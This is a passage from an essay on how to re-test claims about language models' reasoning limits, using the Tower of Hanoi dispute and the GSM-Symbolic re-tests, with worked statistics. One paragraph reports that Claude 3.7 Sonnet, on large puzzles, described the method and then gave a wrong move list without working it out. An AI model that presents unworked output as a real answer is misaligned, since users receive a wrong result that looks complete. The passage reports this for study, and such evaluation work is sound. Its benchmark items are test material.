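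In his 2025 reply, *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but not that image generators had mastered such scenes. He asked GPT-4o for a new picture of five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had also tried a harder scene of his own, and GPT-4o did not get it quite right.

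Marcus's new prompts are less open to contamination than Alexander's old ones, but they have the opposite selection problem. He reports the failures he found without saying how many prompts he tried. A model that fails half of such prompts would produce six failures in about 12 attempts. One that fails 2% would need about 300 attempts, which a determined critic could still make. Either model could be said to still fail, although the second would be far more reliable.

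Measuring the failure rate on new, unscreened questions would do much to settle the dispute. Marcus and Alexander would have to agree beforehand on the kinds of question and on how low the failure rate must be to count as reliable, and then test successive models. If the rate stayed high on new questions while scores on the old prompts rose, Marcus would be right that developers had fixed the examples without fixing the weakness. If the rate fell steeply on new questions too, the weakness itself would have shrunk.

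Davis has already run a somewhat similar test on a different subject. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists an October 2024 study of OpenAI's o1-preview as a follow-up to August 2023 tests of GPT-4 on maths and science problems. He concluded in Marcus's newsletter that the newer model did "very much" better on those problems. This is useful evidence of improvement because Davis was not looking to vindicate the models, but the problems had been public for a year, so o1-preview may have been trained on them.

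Results on closely related questions would show more than the overall rate. Davis and Marcus's 2022 run included three short counting stories. The model worked out that a pool of 60 jurors shrinks to 22 when 38 leave, but it got a story about frogs wrong and said that 15 trophies become 16 after someone sells five and adds one. A person who could do the juror sum would be unlikely to fail the frog question. Single runs are weak evidence, but the pattern fits Marcus's view that this model had no reliable way to keep track of quantities.

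If a current model responded correctly to hundreds of new stories like these, with different objects and longer chains of events, it would be hard to argue that the model had the same weakness. Marcus could still deny that it understood what a frog is.

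## Choosing the model, settings and tools: the Tower of Hanoi dispute

After choosing the questions, a tester still has to choose a model and decide how to run it. These choices were central to a dispute that began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models falls to zero once a puzzle gets large enough. Critics soon replied that the same models could solve large versions of one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, if testers let them write a short program. This puzzle is simple enough that we can calculate how much some of the settings mattered.

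### How much the choices can change a score

Most developers offer models in several tiers, from large and expensive to small and cheap, and a new small model can be weaker than an old large one. On the most recent questions in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, Claude Opus 5.5 got 60.7% right and the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 got 33.9%. Opus 4.8, from an earlier generation, got 56.0%. A tester who compared Opus 4.8 with Sonnet 5.5 would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's models had become much worse at puzzles.

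Whether reasoning is switched on can also matter more than how new the model is. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), models had to follow chains of simple links, such as A to B and B to C. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, made errors less than 1% of the time. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning off, became unreliable once an answer required more than one link. Gemini 3 Flash, also with reasoning off, had an error rate of at most about 22% on the larger problems, so the effect of switching reasoning off differs a lot between models.

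Small losses from several settings can combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine settings, which they treat as independent. A model keeps 63% of its performance if each setting preserves 95%, and 39% if each preserves 90%. They also made a version based on published scores for a coding test. They started from Claude Opus 4.6 at its best, applied the estimated loss from each poorer choice in turn, and ended with about 12% of the original performance. But as they point out, four of their estimates compare different models as well as different settings. The largest loss, 47% for a weaker harness, includes a change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so nobody can tell from it how much the harness contributed. The same problem arises when a re-test changes the model and the settings together.

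### What Apple tested

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, N disks of different sizes are stacked in order on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can move to the third peg only when all the others are on the middle peg, so the player has to move the other N − 1 disks there, move the largest, and then move the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

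The other puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a line, ferrying people across a river, and restacking blocks. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, o3-mini, and a smaller version of R1. They allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and provided no tools. Each model had to write out its solution as a list of moves. A program checked every move, and a single illegal one made the whole answer wrong.

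On small puzzles, the models did about as well without reasoning as with it, and sometimes better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model scored zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about eight disks. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly far below the token limit. Including the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

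Their observation is much narrower than that conclusion. In 2025, a few named models, working in one response and without tools, rarely or never wrote out an error-free solution for nine or more disks. A model that failed 25 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 11%.

Near the number of disks where accuracy collapses, success depends on how many attempts a model gets. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts. If its attempts were independent, it would have had a 63% chance of at least one success in five, and a simple program could have picked out the correct answer. Shojaee and colleagues found a similar effect on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Models without reasoning did about as well as those with it when given enough attempts to use the same number of tokens.

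### What the output limit explains

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had reached their limit on output length. He wrote the reply largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus, and estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write. The table applies this estimate and also shows how likely a hypothetical model that gets one move in 500 wrong would be to list every move correctly.

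| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a faultless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 78% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.03% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

No model could solve the puzzle for 13 or more disks in the required format, because the list of moves would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. Apple's researchers included such puzzles in the first version of their paper and removed them when they revised it. Even the answer for 12 disks may not fit, because the prompt also asked models to include the complete list of moves in their reasoning, and two copies would take about 82,000 tokens. But the list for eight disks takes up only 4% of the limit, so the limit does not explain why the models failed with eight.

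The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain the collapse. He had assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list of moves after every move, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. This put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models began to fail. Readers pointed out that models do not rewrite the list, and Lawsen corrected his estimate to 12 or 13 disks and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before that. He also corrected a statement that he had used five tokens per move, when his formula used ten. According to The Decoder, he described the comment as a joke filled with errors, and Marcus dismissed it for that reason in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of the comment's other objections still deserve an answer.

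### Slips, early stops and bad luck

The last column of the table shows how a model could seem to collapse without any sudden change in how it works. The imaginary model has the same small error rate throughout, yet its score falls from 78% at seven disks to 13% at ten, because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

Accumulated slips only partly explain the failures, because the models must also have made more errors per move on larger puzzles. At a constant error rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves on a large puzzle as on a small one, and the imaginary model would make a mistake within its first 100 moves in only 18% of runs. But Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistake typically came within about 100 moves on ten disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 on 12 disks, although it had made more than 100 correct moves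 on ten.

The researchers also checked whether random token sampling caused the failures. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which removes that randomness, and it failed completely at eight disks. With random sampling it had done slightly better, solving some eight-disk puzzles, and did not fail completely until nine.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, reran the test for *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, a 2025 LessWrong post, and found a more ordinary reason for some of the failures by reading the answers. On puzzles with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the full list of moves would take too many tokens, described the correct method, and then gave a wrong list without working it out. This would explain why the models wrote less reasoning on larger puzzles, and why including the method in the prompt made no difference, since the model could already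 describe it.

The economist Kevin Bryan, quoted in thezvi's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, suggested why models might do this. He argued that developers train reasoning models to give approximate answers, as a person would if given five minutes for an hour's work. If he is right, it is more accurate to say that these models don't write out the solution than that they can't. But people who used them still got a wrong list of moves, and neither Chan nor Bryan explains the failures at eight disks, which is fewer than the number at which Chan saw Claude give up.

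Some failures are plain mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model running without reasoning, on a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves. At move 23 the model put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It made more illegal moves, then stopped at move 63 with the claim that all the disks had reached the last peg. A score of zero doesn't show whether the model made a mistake, ran out of tokens or stopped trying, so a tester has to read a sample of the failed answers.

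A better prompt can also separate these causes. With the prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), a model has to give only the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle, about as many as in a complete five-disk solution. The prompt explains how to find each move and shuffles the disks' labels, so that a model cannot just recite a familiar solution. If a model did as well on these 30 moves as on a similar five-disk puzzle, its trouble with ten disks would come from the length of the answer, not the size of the puzzle.

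### Impossible river crossings

Lawsen's strongest objection concerned the river puzzle. N actors and their N agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. A solution exists only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Apple's paper used a boat size of three for all the larger puzzles, so the models scored zero on puzzles with six or more pairs, which are impossible to solve.

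Chan made the same point. One of his readers noticed that the appendix seemed to describe the three-person boat as meant for up to five pairs, so the researchers may have used a bigger boat for larger puzzles. The researchers' reply does not settle this. They removed the puzzles with six or more pairs, calling them less suitable, and argued that their finding still stood because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

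Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested that argument in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, ten times each. The model had little difficulty with a boat that held two, including on the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed. The number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle. With a boat that held four, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. With a boat that held three, it struggled with four pairs and especially with five, where very few sequences of moves work.

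Gemini 2.5 Pro's success shows that the failure with three pairs was not common to all reasoning models of the time. It does not show that Apple's result was wrong, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not among the models Apple tested. The puzzle's wording may also have affected the results. Chan found that models did much better on the three-pair puzzle under its familiar names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than with actors and agents. He suspected that they were remembering a published solution. If so, their higher scores with the familiar wording would not show better planning.

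### Solving the puzzle one move at a time

The Spanish team also tested the output limit directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached, so that no single answer was long. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. A shortage of tokens could not explain this, so the test confirmed part of Apple's result. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, having trouble with as few as four disks. They usually made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

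Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues then solved the puzzle for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and did not let it write code. Each request contained the solution method, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. A program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each request until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

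Suppose that the model gets a single move right with probability p, and that its wrong answers all agree, which is the worst case. If a move needs a lead of k votes to win, then

chance that the right move wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

GPT-4.1 mini made roughly one error per 1,000 moves when its answers were short. Without voting, that rate would give it a 36% chance of solving ten disks and practically no chance of solving 20. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, a wrong move wins about once in a billion moves, and the chance of solving 20 disks without an error rises to 99.9%. Voting works only if the model makes different mistakes each time. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled moves twice, and no move went wrong in both runs.

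OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 mini two months before Apple's paper appeared, so this success did not depend on a newer model. The program kept track of the position and corrected errors, and the prompt supplied the method. The result shows that a system built on language models of that period could carry out a long procedure without code. It does not show whether a model can do so alone in one long answer, which is what Apple tested.

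Voting fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this when they tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on Apple's checkers puzzle without tools. Most moves were easy, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra checker to a long row of identical blue ones, and o4-mini tended to lose a red one. These are errors in copying out the board, and the difficult moves differed between models, which suggests that the puzzle itself was not the obstacle. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but have not tried it.

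Models also still collapse on other puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models did well on puzzles up to a certain size and then failed abruptly, despite large token budgets. It concludes, more modestly than Apple, that reasoning becomes unreliable on larger puzzles, and warns against inferring that the models stop reasoning. Nobody seems to have published results from Apple's original Hanoi prompts on a frontier model from late 2026, so it is unclear at what size such a model would fail.

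### Changing the model and the settings separately

To find out why a score has changed, a tester should run the old and new models, each under both the old and new settings. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Old settings | New settings | Gain from the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| New model | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| Gain from the model | 25 points | 45 points | |

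The new model scores 25 points higher than the old one under the old settings and 45 points higher under the new ones, so the size of the improvement depends on the settings. Someone who compared only the original 30% with the latest 90% might credit the new model with all 60 points. That total can be split into 25 points from changing the model alone, 15 from changing the settings alone, and 20 that appear only when both change. Those last 20 points might come from a tool that only the new model knew how to use.

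Testing the old model under the new settings shows how much of its original failure was due to the first test. The old model scored 45% under these settings, so the first test understated its ability somewhat, but most of the limitation was real. If it had scored 85%, the original failure would have been mostly a result of how people tested it.

Pushkin and Abbé published enough results to fill in such a table for the checkers puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour, which takes 195 moves. They varied whether a program combined the model's predictions from two successive positions.

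| | Separate predictions | Combined predictions | Gain from combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% | 76% | 76 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 100% | 28 points |
| Gain from the model | 72 points | 24 points | |

Here the better setting narrowed the gap between the models. GPT-5.2 could not gain more than 28 points because it reached 100%, and a harder puzzle might have shown a larger gain. With 50 runs behind each score, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 72 and 24 points. The models differ in size as well as age, so the table does not measure a year's progress. For o4-mini, the full method also used about 7 million tokens per solution, 15 times as many as asking once for each move.

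"New settings" usually means several changes at once, so the four scores cannot show which one mattered. Testing every combination of seven settings, each with two options, would take 128 runs per model. A tester can start with the settings most likely to have caused the original failure and change them one at a time. For Apple's Hanoi test, these would be the output limit, a prompt that requires the complete list of moves, and splitting the task into steps.

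A fair comparison also gives each model the same number of practice questions and the same time for adjusting the prompt. If a tester works for a week on a prompt for the new model and then reuses it for the old one, part of the apparent gain from the model will come from that week's work. Some combinations may be impossible to test, for example because the old model has no reasoning mode. The tester should leave those cells empty instead of estimating them.

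### Whether a program counts as an answer

Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Listing every move would have taken more than 300,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues do not accept that this answers their claim. They compare it to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software can do them. The teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so a model could reproduce one from memory. Meyerson and colleagues also ruled out code, because they wanted to study how language models carry out long procedures.

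Chan asks why anyone should judge the model alone when products such as ChatGPT include a tool for running code. He adds that he couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake either, and would write a program instead. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, Marcus concedes that many people fail at eight disks, but argues that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably. This argument supports Chan as much as Marcus, since a model that writes and runs a program is also using a computer to do that work.

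Which side is right depends on the claim. A run with tools is a fair test of the claim "AI cannot solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi", and refutes it, but it does not test the claim "this model cannot write out 1,023 correct moves unaided". Apple's broader conclusion about generalizable reasoning is harder to test with either kind of run. The unaided run tests both understanding the method and carrying it out hundreds of times, and in the run with tools, the model may have memorized the program. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after Apple's paper, so failing at a long list of easy steps evidently did not prevent success at short, difficult proofs.

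Shojaee and colleagues also doubt that a model that cannot follow steps reliably could write complex code. Lawsen's trial is a small piece of evidence against this, because some of the same models wrote a correct program for a puzzle that they could not solve without code. Shojaee and colleagues do accept that testing with tools is informative when no standard program exists and the model has to work one out. Both sides could therefore learn from a new variant of the puzzle, such as one that starts with the disks scattered and bans moves between two of the pegs. A tester could give models this variant with and without code and report both scores.

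### When the old model is no longer available

When companies withdraw old models, nobody outside those companies can run them again. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own servers, so anyone with the same files and enough hardware can repeat that part of the experiment. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Anthropic's service, and others can repeat those runs only while Anthropic offers that version.

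In the invented example, a tester without access to the old model would have its published score of 30% and could still measure the new model's scores, 55% under the old settings and 90% under the new ones. The tester would then know that the new model is 25 points better under the old settings and gains 35 points from the new ones. But without the old model's score under the new settings, the tester couldn't tell whether the first test had understated the old model's ability. The new model's 35-point gain wouldn't be a reliable basis for estimating that score, since the old model gained only 15 points from the same change.

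If the original researchers published the old model's answers, the tester can regrade them to find impossible puzzles, grading errors and answers in which the model stopped early. Regrading can't show how the model would have responded to a better prompt. The tester can also run a similar model from the same period whose files are still available. DeepSeek-R1 would be a reasonable substitute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi, because Apple's researchers tested both and found similar collapses. The tester should first confirm that the substitute reproduces its published score under the old settings, and should report the results under the substitute's name.

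## Checking the questions and the statistics: the GSM-Symbolic re-tests

A program can check every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so nobody in that dispute disagreed about which answers were wrong. With questions in ordinary language, though, a tester may mark an answer wrong when the question itself was flawed. A tester can also overestimate how much evidence a set of scores provides. Both problems affect a well-known finding about school mathematics, which two teams re-tested in 2026.

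### One hundred problems in several forms

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models solve word problems by reasoning or by imitating solutions from their training data. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. They also made versions with an extra clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer.

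| Form | Problem | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls were in the tube? | 14 |
| Changed names and numbers | Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings, and the balls bring the total to 238. | 90 |
| Irrelevant clause (from another template) | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. How many does he have? | 190 |

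Mirzadeh and colleagues show that OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both answered 185 on the kiwi problem because they subtracted the five small kiwis.

The researchers tested 25 models. They gave each model eight solved examples before each problem and asked for step-by-step working. The table shows five of the results, using the instruction-tuned version of each open model.

| Model | Original 100 problems | Changed names and numbers | Irrelevant clause |
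|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Changing the names and numbers barely changed GPT-4o's score but lowered Gemma 2's by about eight points. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered every model's score, GPT-4o's by 32 points and Phi-3-mini's by more than 60. From both results, Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce the steps of solutions they have seen.

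That inference is both a claim about models as a class and an explanation. It rests on two separate findings, one about irrelevant clauses and one about names and numbers, and re-testing either finding does not test the other.

### Were the clauses irrelevant?

Mirzadeh and colleagues published the problems with changed names and numbers but not the ones with irrelevant clauses, so nobody outside their team can repeat that part of the test exactly. In March 2026 a group of testers built a substitute. They took ten versions of each of the 100 problems and had Claude Opus 4.6 add an irrelevant clause to each version, guided by the three examples in the original paper, which produced 945 usable problems. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which was current when the original paper appeared.

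On all 945 problems, the drop reappeared at almost its original size. The testers then had GPT-5.5 classify each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and it judged only 117 (12%) to be truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the models scored at most about two points lower than they did without the clause, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

| Kept as truly irrelevant | Removed as ambiguous |
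|---|---|
| A shop takes 15% off orders of 50 or more anchors (the order is smaller) | A review changes three of Qasim's three-point baskets to two-pointers |
| Luis took three unpaid days off in February (the question is about a later month) | The items cost €12 each in last month's sale |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | The same bags held 8 kilograms each last season |

The basketball clause was supposed to be irrelevant, but it arguably changes the problem so much that a model that lowers Qasim's total by three points gives a better answer than the one in the answer key.

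On the audited problems, the drop disappeared for GPT-4o as well as for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o is an old model, so its result can't be explained by later models getting better at ignoring irrelevant clauses. At least part of the original failure therefore came from the questions, and the claim that models like GPT-4o cannot ignore irrelevant information was too strong when it was published.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models made these errors because their training data contained mostly problems in which every number matters, so the models learned to use every number in their calculations. The testers argue that the errors came from a reasonable reading of the question, since people rarely mention that some fruit is small unless it matters. Both explanations predict errors on ambiguous clauses, but only the first predicts many errors on clauses that plainly don't matter. GPT-4o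 made few such errors, which favours the testers' explanation for that model.

The marking rule may also have added to the errors on ambiguous problems. As in the original paper, the testers took the last number in a response as the answer. A model that answered 190 kiwis and then mentioned that 185 were of normal size would have scored zero.

### Can a model audit the questions?

The weakest part of this re-test is the audit, because language models did all of it. Claude Opus also sorted the clauses and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. The testers report a kappa of 0.32 for the agreement between the two. Kappa compares how often two judges agree with how often they would agree by chance:

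κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.32 is low, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the reported kappa refers to the choice between keeping and removing a clause, the auditors agreed on about 73% of the clauses, compared with the 61% expected if they had kept 12% and 36% at random. Claude would then have kept roughly 100 of the 117 clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, which would mean they disagreed mostly about how strict to be and much less about which clauses were the clearest. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on Claude's larger selection of about 340 problems, so the result does not depend on using the stricter auditor.

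A more serious worry is that both auditors could share the weakness being tested. Suppose language models tend to treat a number as relevant when a careful person would ignore it. An auditor with the same tendency would label the problems with the most tempting clauses "ambiguous" and remove them. Other models would then do well on the remaining problems, even if the removed ones were fair. Humanity's Last Exam used the opposite filter, keeping the questions that models got wrong.

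Some of the removed clauses support this suspicion. It is hard to see why GPT-5.5 removed the clause about last month's sale price, which doesn't affect today's price, but kept the one about Luis's days off in an earlier month.

The examples in the original paper also include both clear errors and ambiguous questions. In one, Liam buys school supplies at prices that the problem describes as current, and the added clause says that prices were 10% lower last year. Mirzadeh and colleagues show that o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. The wording is clear enough that a careful reader would not do this. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A reader could reasonably leave out the donated ones, as o1-preview and o1-mini did.

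The most direct check would be to give the removed problems to people who haven't seen the auditors' labels. If nearly everyone ignored the clause, the problem would be fair and a model that used the clause would be wrong. If people split between two answers, the problem would be ambiguous and should not count against any model. This check would be easy to run, because the problems require only grade-school arithmetic.

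Mirzadeh and colleagues had already found evidence that ambiguity does not fully explain small models' results. They replaced the eight solved examples with problems that also contained irrelevant clauses, and whose solutions ignored them. This should have made the intended reading clear. Yet Phi-3-medium's score fell from 29.4% to 22.6%, and Llama 3 8B's rose only from 18.6% to 19.2%. They report this experiment only for smaller models, so it does not conflict with GPT-4o's result on the audited problems.

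Control clauses can reduce the reliance on auditors. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write new irrelevant clauses for the same templates. It paired each with two filler clauses, one that used the same number in a context with nothing to calculate and one that contained no number. When models wrote out their steps, the filler with a number lowered accuracy by about 5 points, roughly half as much as the irrelevant clauses did. The filler without a number made no measurable difference. An extra number therefore lowered accuracy even when a reasonable reader would have had little reason to use it. The rest of the drop caused by the irrelevant clauses could come from ambiguity or from those clauses being more tempting to use.

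Irrelevant statements also still cause errors outside English. *DAGGER* (2026) tests models on mathematics problems in Bangla with distracting statements added. The score of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems, and models trained for reasoning lost between 14 and 20 points. The most harmful statements gave quantities for people or things closely related to the subject of the problem. These results do not contradict the re-test of GPT-4o, since the models, language and clauses all differ. But they do show that three models and 117 English problems are too narrow a basis for concluding that ambiguity alone caused the effect.

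### Why 5,000 problems count as far fewer

The questions behind the finding about changed names and numbers are clear, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

Gemma 2 9B scored 87.0% on the original problems and averaged 79.1% over the 50 sets of new ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the 7.9-point difference as if the 87.0% were exact. The 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the standard error of their average is 3.0 ÷ √50, or about 0.4 points, a small fraction of the difference. But the 87.0% is also uncertain, because the model answered each original problem only once. A score of 87 out of 100 has a 95% range of about 79% to 92%, which just includes the average on the new problems.

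Ivanova and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, using a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. For 21 of the 25 models, they found no significant difference between scores on the original and the changed problems. Three models did significantly worse on the changed problems, and one did significantly better. When irrelevant clauses were added, however, every model's score fell significantly, so chance cannot explain that drop. Doubt about it came instead from an audit of the questions.

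Ivanova and colleagues also show that the spread in scores across the 50 sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking, is ordinary. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each of 100 independent problems, its scores on different sets will have a standard deviation of about 4 points through luck alone. Gemma 2's scores had a standard deviation of only 3 points.

Two of the four significant differences are doubtful. In the original paper's results, the plain and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B both scored 25.6% on the changed problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score. A copying error seems likely, and it would affect both the largest fall and the only significant rise.

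A second 2026 team re-ran 20 of the original models, all open and with at most 27 billion parameters. It tested no newer models, so its results bear on the strength of the original evidence, not on what current models can do. Plain Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the original problems and 47.7% on the changed ones, so its earlier large fall did not recur. Plain Llama 3 8B now fell, from 55.0% to 47.4%. Some scores differed from the published ones by more than 20 points, possibly because the original paper does not identify the exact model snapshots.

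The team analysed its results with a model that statisticians write as

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

In words, the chance of a correct answer depends on whether the problem is an original or a changed version (Variant) and on which of the 100 problems it is (Id). The term (1|Id) gives each problem its own level of difficulty. Written out in full, the model is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × V + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a changed version, u is the adjustment for the particular problem, and b is the effect of changing the names and numbers. For phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the change multiplies the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.23. If phi-2 would solve the original problem half the time, it would solve a changed version 19% of the time.

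The adjustments matter because problems differ so much in difficulty. According to the same analysis, if phi-2 has a 50% chance of solving a typical problem, it has about a 92% chance of solving one that is one standard deviation easier and an 8% chance of solving one that is one standard deviation harder. Its successes and failures therefore mostly cluster by problem. If a model does not realise that the bouncy balls are part of Valeria's 238 toys, it will probably fail all 50 versions of the problem, and those 50 failures are evidence of one misunderstanding.

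A standard formula converts such clustered answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = total ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions of each problem, and r is the correlation between answers to versions of the same problem. The table uses m = 50 and a total of 5,000, and gives the standard error for a model that scores 80%.

| Correlation r | Effective number of problems | Standard error |
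|---|---|---|
| 0 (versions unrelated) | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| 0.5 | 196 | 2.9 points |
| 1 (all versions succeed or fail together) | 100 | 4.0 points |

The formula also shows that a tester who wants more certainty gains more by writing new problems than by generating more versions of the old ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten versions of each of 100 problems are worth 182 independent problems. Increasing the number of versions to 50 per problem raises that figure only to 196, while keeping ten versions and increasing the number of problems to 200 raises it to 364.

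Testers often make the mistake of counting every answer as independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing models, which includes a correction for this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A result that should read "80%, give or take 5 points" would then read "80%, give or take 2 or 3". The usual remedy is to resample whole problems. The tester repeatedly draws 100 problems at random from the set of 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the versions of each, and records how much the score varies between draws. The testers who rebuilt the irrelevant clauses did this for their full set.

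When the analysis accounted for each problem's difficulty, 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The usual significance threshold produces one false positive in 20 tests on average, so the team also corrected for the number of tests, after which only phi-2's change remained significant. Still, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the changed problems, and eight significant results before correction are more than chance would normally produce. The models' results are not independent, though, because all 20 models answered the same 100 original problems. If those originals were slightly easier than their new versions, every model would show a drop.

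Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to Ivanova and colleagues in a later version of their paper. They accept that most of their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem can still solve it when the names change, so a model that solves the original but fails a renamed version has not understood it. In their data, Gemma 2 9B sometimes fails in this way. This is good evidence that the model is inconsistent, and a test of averages cannot refute it. But Mirzadeh and colleagues are holding models to a standard of near-perfect consistency, and they offer only argument to support their belief that people would meet it. Saying that a model is inconsistent is also a much weaker claim than saying that it cannot reason.

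### Harder sums

The new versions were harder in one respect, because their numbers were larger. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template for the toy problem requires a total of at least 100, so it cannot produce the original problem, whose total is 62. The 2026 team confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole set. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked for this and concluded that the numbers were not significantly larger.

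Larger numbers can lower a model's score even when it understands the problem. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini added numbers correctly and used this to estimate its chance of getting all three sums in the toy problem right. The estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the 5.9-point drop in the model's overall score, although the estimate comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B the gap was under one point, so the explanation fits some models much better than others.

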